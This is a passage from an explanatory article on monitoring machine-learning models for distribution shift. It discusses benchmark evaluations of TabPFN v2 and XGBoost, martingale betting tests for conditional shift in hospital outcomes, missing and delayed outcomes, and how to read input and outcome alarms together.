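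However, that measure can't detect a pure conditional shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reuses it and gives its formula, which compares the means and covariances of a neural network's hidden features in the two populations. The features depend only on inputs, so the measure is zero whenever P(X) stays the same. The absence of a relationship in TableShift is therefore no evidence that conditional shift is rare. The correlation with the share of positive outcomes doesn't show how common conditional shift is either, because that share can change through P(X), P(Y|X) or both.

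Cheng and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine datasets from these two benchmarks. They report that both TabPFN v2 and XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, were less accurate under conditional shift than under covariate shift, and that XGBoost was the more accurate of the two in both cases. Part of the difference between shift types may come from harder tasks, since even on test cases from the training population, XGBoost averaged about 81% on the three census datasets with mainly conditional shift and 85% on the three with mainly covariate shift. The study also can't show how common each type of shift is, because the researchers chose the datasets.

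### Monitoring outcomes one at a time

A hospital that tests for conditional shift every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Sequential methods avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

Suppose the model gives older patients a 30% risk of readmission, and the hospital wants to know if the risk has risen to 40%. It starts with an imaginary $1. Each readmission multiplies this stake by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, and each patient who isn't readmitted multiplies it by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If the risk is still 30%, the average multiplier is

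0.3 × (0.4/0.3) + 0.7 × (0.6/0.7) = 1,

so the hospital can't expect to make money. A process like this is called a martingale, and the probability that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the hospital keeps betting. If the risk has risen to 40%, the stake tends to reach $20 after about 130 patients.

Each bet depends on the patient's own predicted risk, so a change in the age mix can't raise a false alarm if the predictions were accurate before the change. This guarantee fails if the model was already inaccurate. For example, if the true risk had always been 36%, the stake would tend to grow without any shift.

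Conformal martingales don't require a correct model. They rank each new case's prediction error among past errors and bet against the assumption that every rank is equally likely. This assumption holds when old and new cases come from the same distribution. A change in P(Y|X) can break it, but so can covariate shift. Suppose errors are always larger for older patients, who made up 20% of past cases and now make up 70%. Then 70% of new errors fall among the largest 20% of past errors, and the martingale grows even though P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

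The weighted conformal martingales that Prinster and colleagues proposed in 2025 address this by weighting past cases to match the new inputs. In the example, the errors of older patients carry 70% of the weight, so we would expect 70% of new errors to fall among them. If the weights are accurate, further growth in the stake points to conditional shift. A second martingale that uses only inputs can show whether P(X) has also changed. When the new inputs barely overlap with the old ones, no weights can make the ranks reliable, and an alarm may mean only that the new cases are unlike those the model has seen.

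### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes may arrive too late to prevent much harm. If the new drug raises five-year survival from 60% to 80%, a hospital that waits the full five years needs only about 33 patients for a similar betting test to reach $20. If it monitors first-year deaths instead, it needs about 150 patients, because with constant hazards the drug lowers first-year mortality from 9.7% to 4.4%. A hospital that treats 300 such patients a year would typically detect the change after about 18 months with one-year outcomes, and after just over five years with five-year outcomes. The one-year test would miss a drug that only affects later survival. Both tests need to allow for censoring.

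Missing outcomes can also look like a shift, as in the earlier example of frail patients whom the hospital lost track of. Similarly, if a second hospital opens nearby and takes some of the returning patients, the first hospital's recorded readmission rate can fall even though patients are just as likely to be readmitted somewhere.

A lender that approves only applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 10% never learns whether the others would have defaulted, so it can't test for conditional shift among them. This is another failure of overlap, and it can persist however much data the lender collects. If the chance of observing an outcome depends only on recorded inputs and is never zero, the analyst can correct for the missing outcomes by weighting. For example, a hospital that phones a random 5% of the patients it would otherwise lose track of can count each patient it phones 20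 times, but the estimate will be less precise.

Using a model can itself change P(Y|X). Suppose doctors arrange home visits for patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, and the visits lower these patients' readmission rate from 30% to 20%. The monitor will correctly detect a conditional shift. But a model retrained on these outcomes without a record of the visits would predict a lower risk for these patients, and the doctors might then stop the visits that had lowered the readmission rate. The hospital should record the visits so that it can estimate what the risk would be if patients weren't visited.

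### Combining input scores with outcomes

An input score is available as soon as a patient arrives, while an outcome monitor can detect changes that leave the inputs looking normal. A hospital that uses both could interpret their alarms as follows:

| Input alarm | Outcome alarm where inputs overlap | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Covariate shift | Collect outcomes for the unfamiliar patients |
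| No | Yes | Conditional shift with familiar inputs, such as a new drug | Find the affected region and look for a missing variable |
| Yes | Yes | Both kinds of shift, or an unmeasured variable that affects inputs and outcomes | Use DISDE to see which part matters more |
| No | No | No shift, or too few outcomes to detect one | Check how large a change the monitor could have missed |

The outcome alarm should use only cases from the region of overlap. Otherwise, a bad prediction for a patient with an 11 cm tumor could look like evidence of conditional shift when the model simply had too few similar training cases.

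The input score can also help decide whose outcomes to collect first. Suppose a hospital can phone only 100 of its 1,000 discharged patients, and its detector has flagged 50. A random sample would include about 5 flagged patients, too few to learn much about them. If the hospital instead phones all 50 and a random 50 of the rest, it learns what happened to every flagged patient. But the standard error of the estimated readmission rate among unflagged patients rises from 4.7 to 6.5 percentage points, assuming a rate near 30%. A change like the new drug would appear among these unflagged patients, so the hospital shouldn't phone only the flagged ones.

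Even a few outcomes can help improve a model. Zeng and colleagues converted census records into text and used a language model to turn the text into numerical inputs for a small neural network. They continued training the network on 32 labeled cases from the new state and used another 32 to choose its settings. On the insurance task, the extra training raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 shifts and by 5.4 points over the 500 in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed most.
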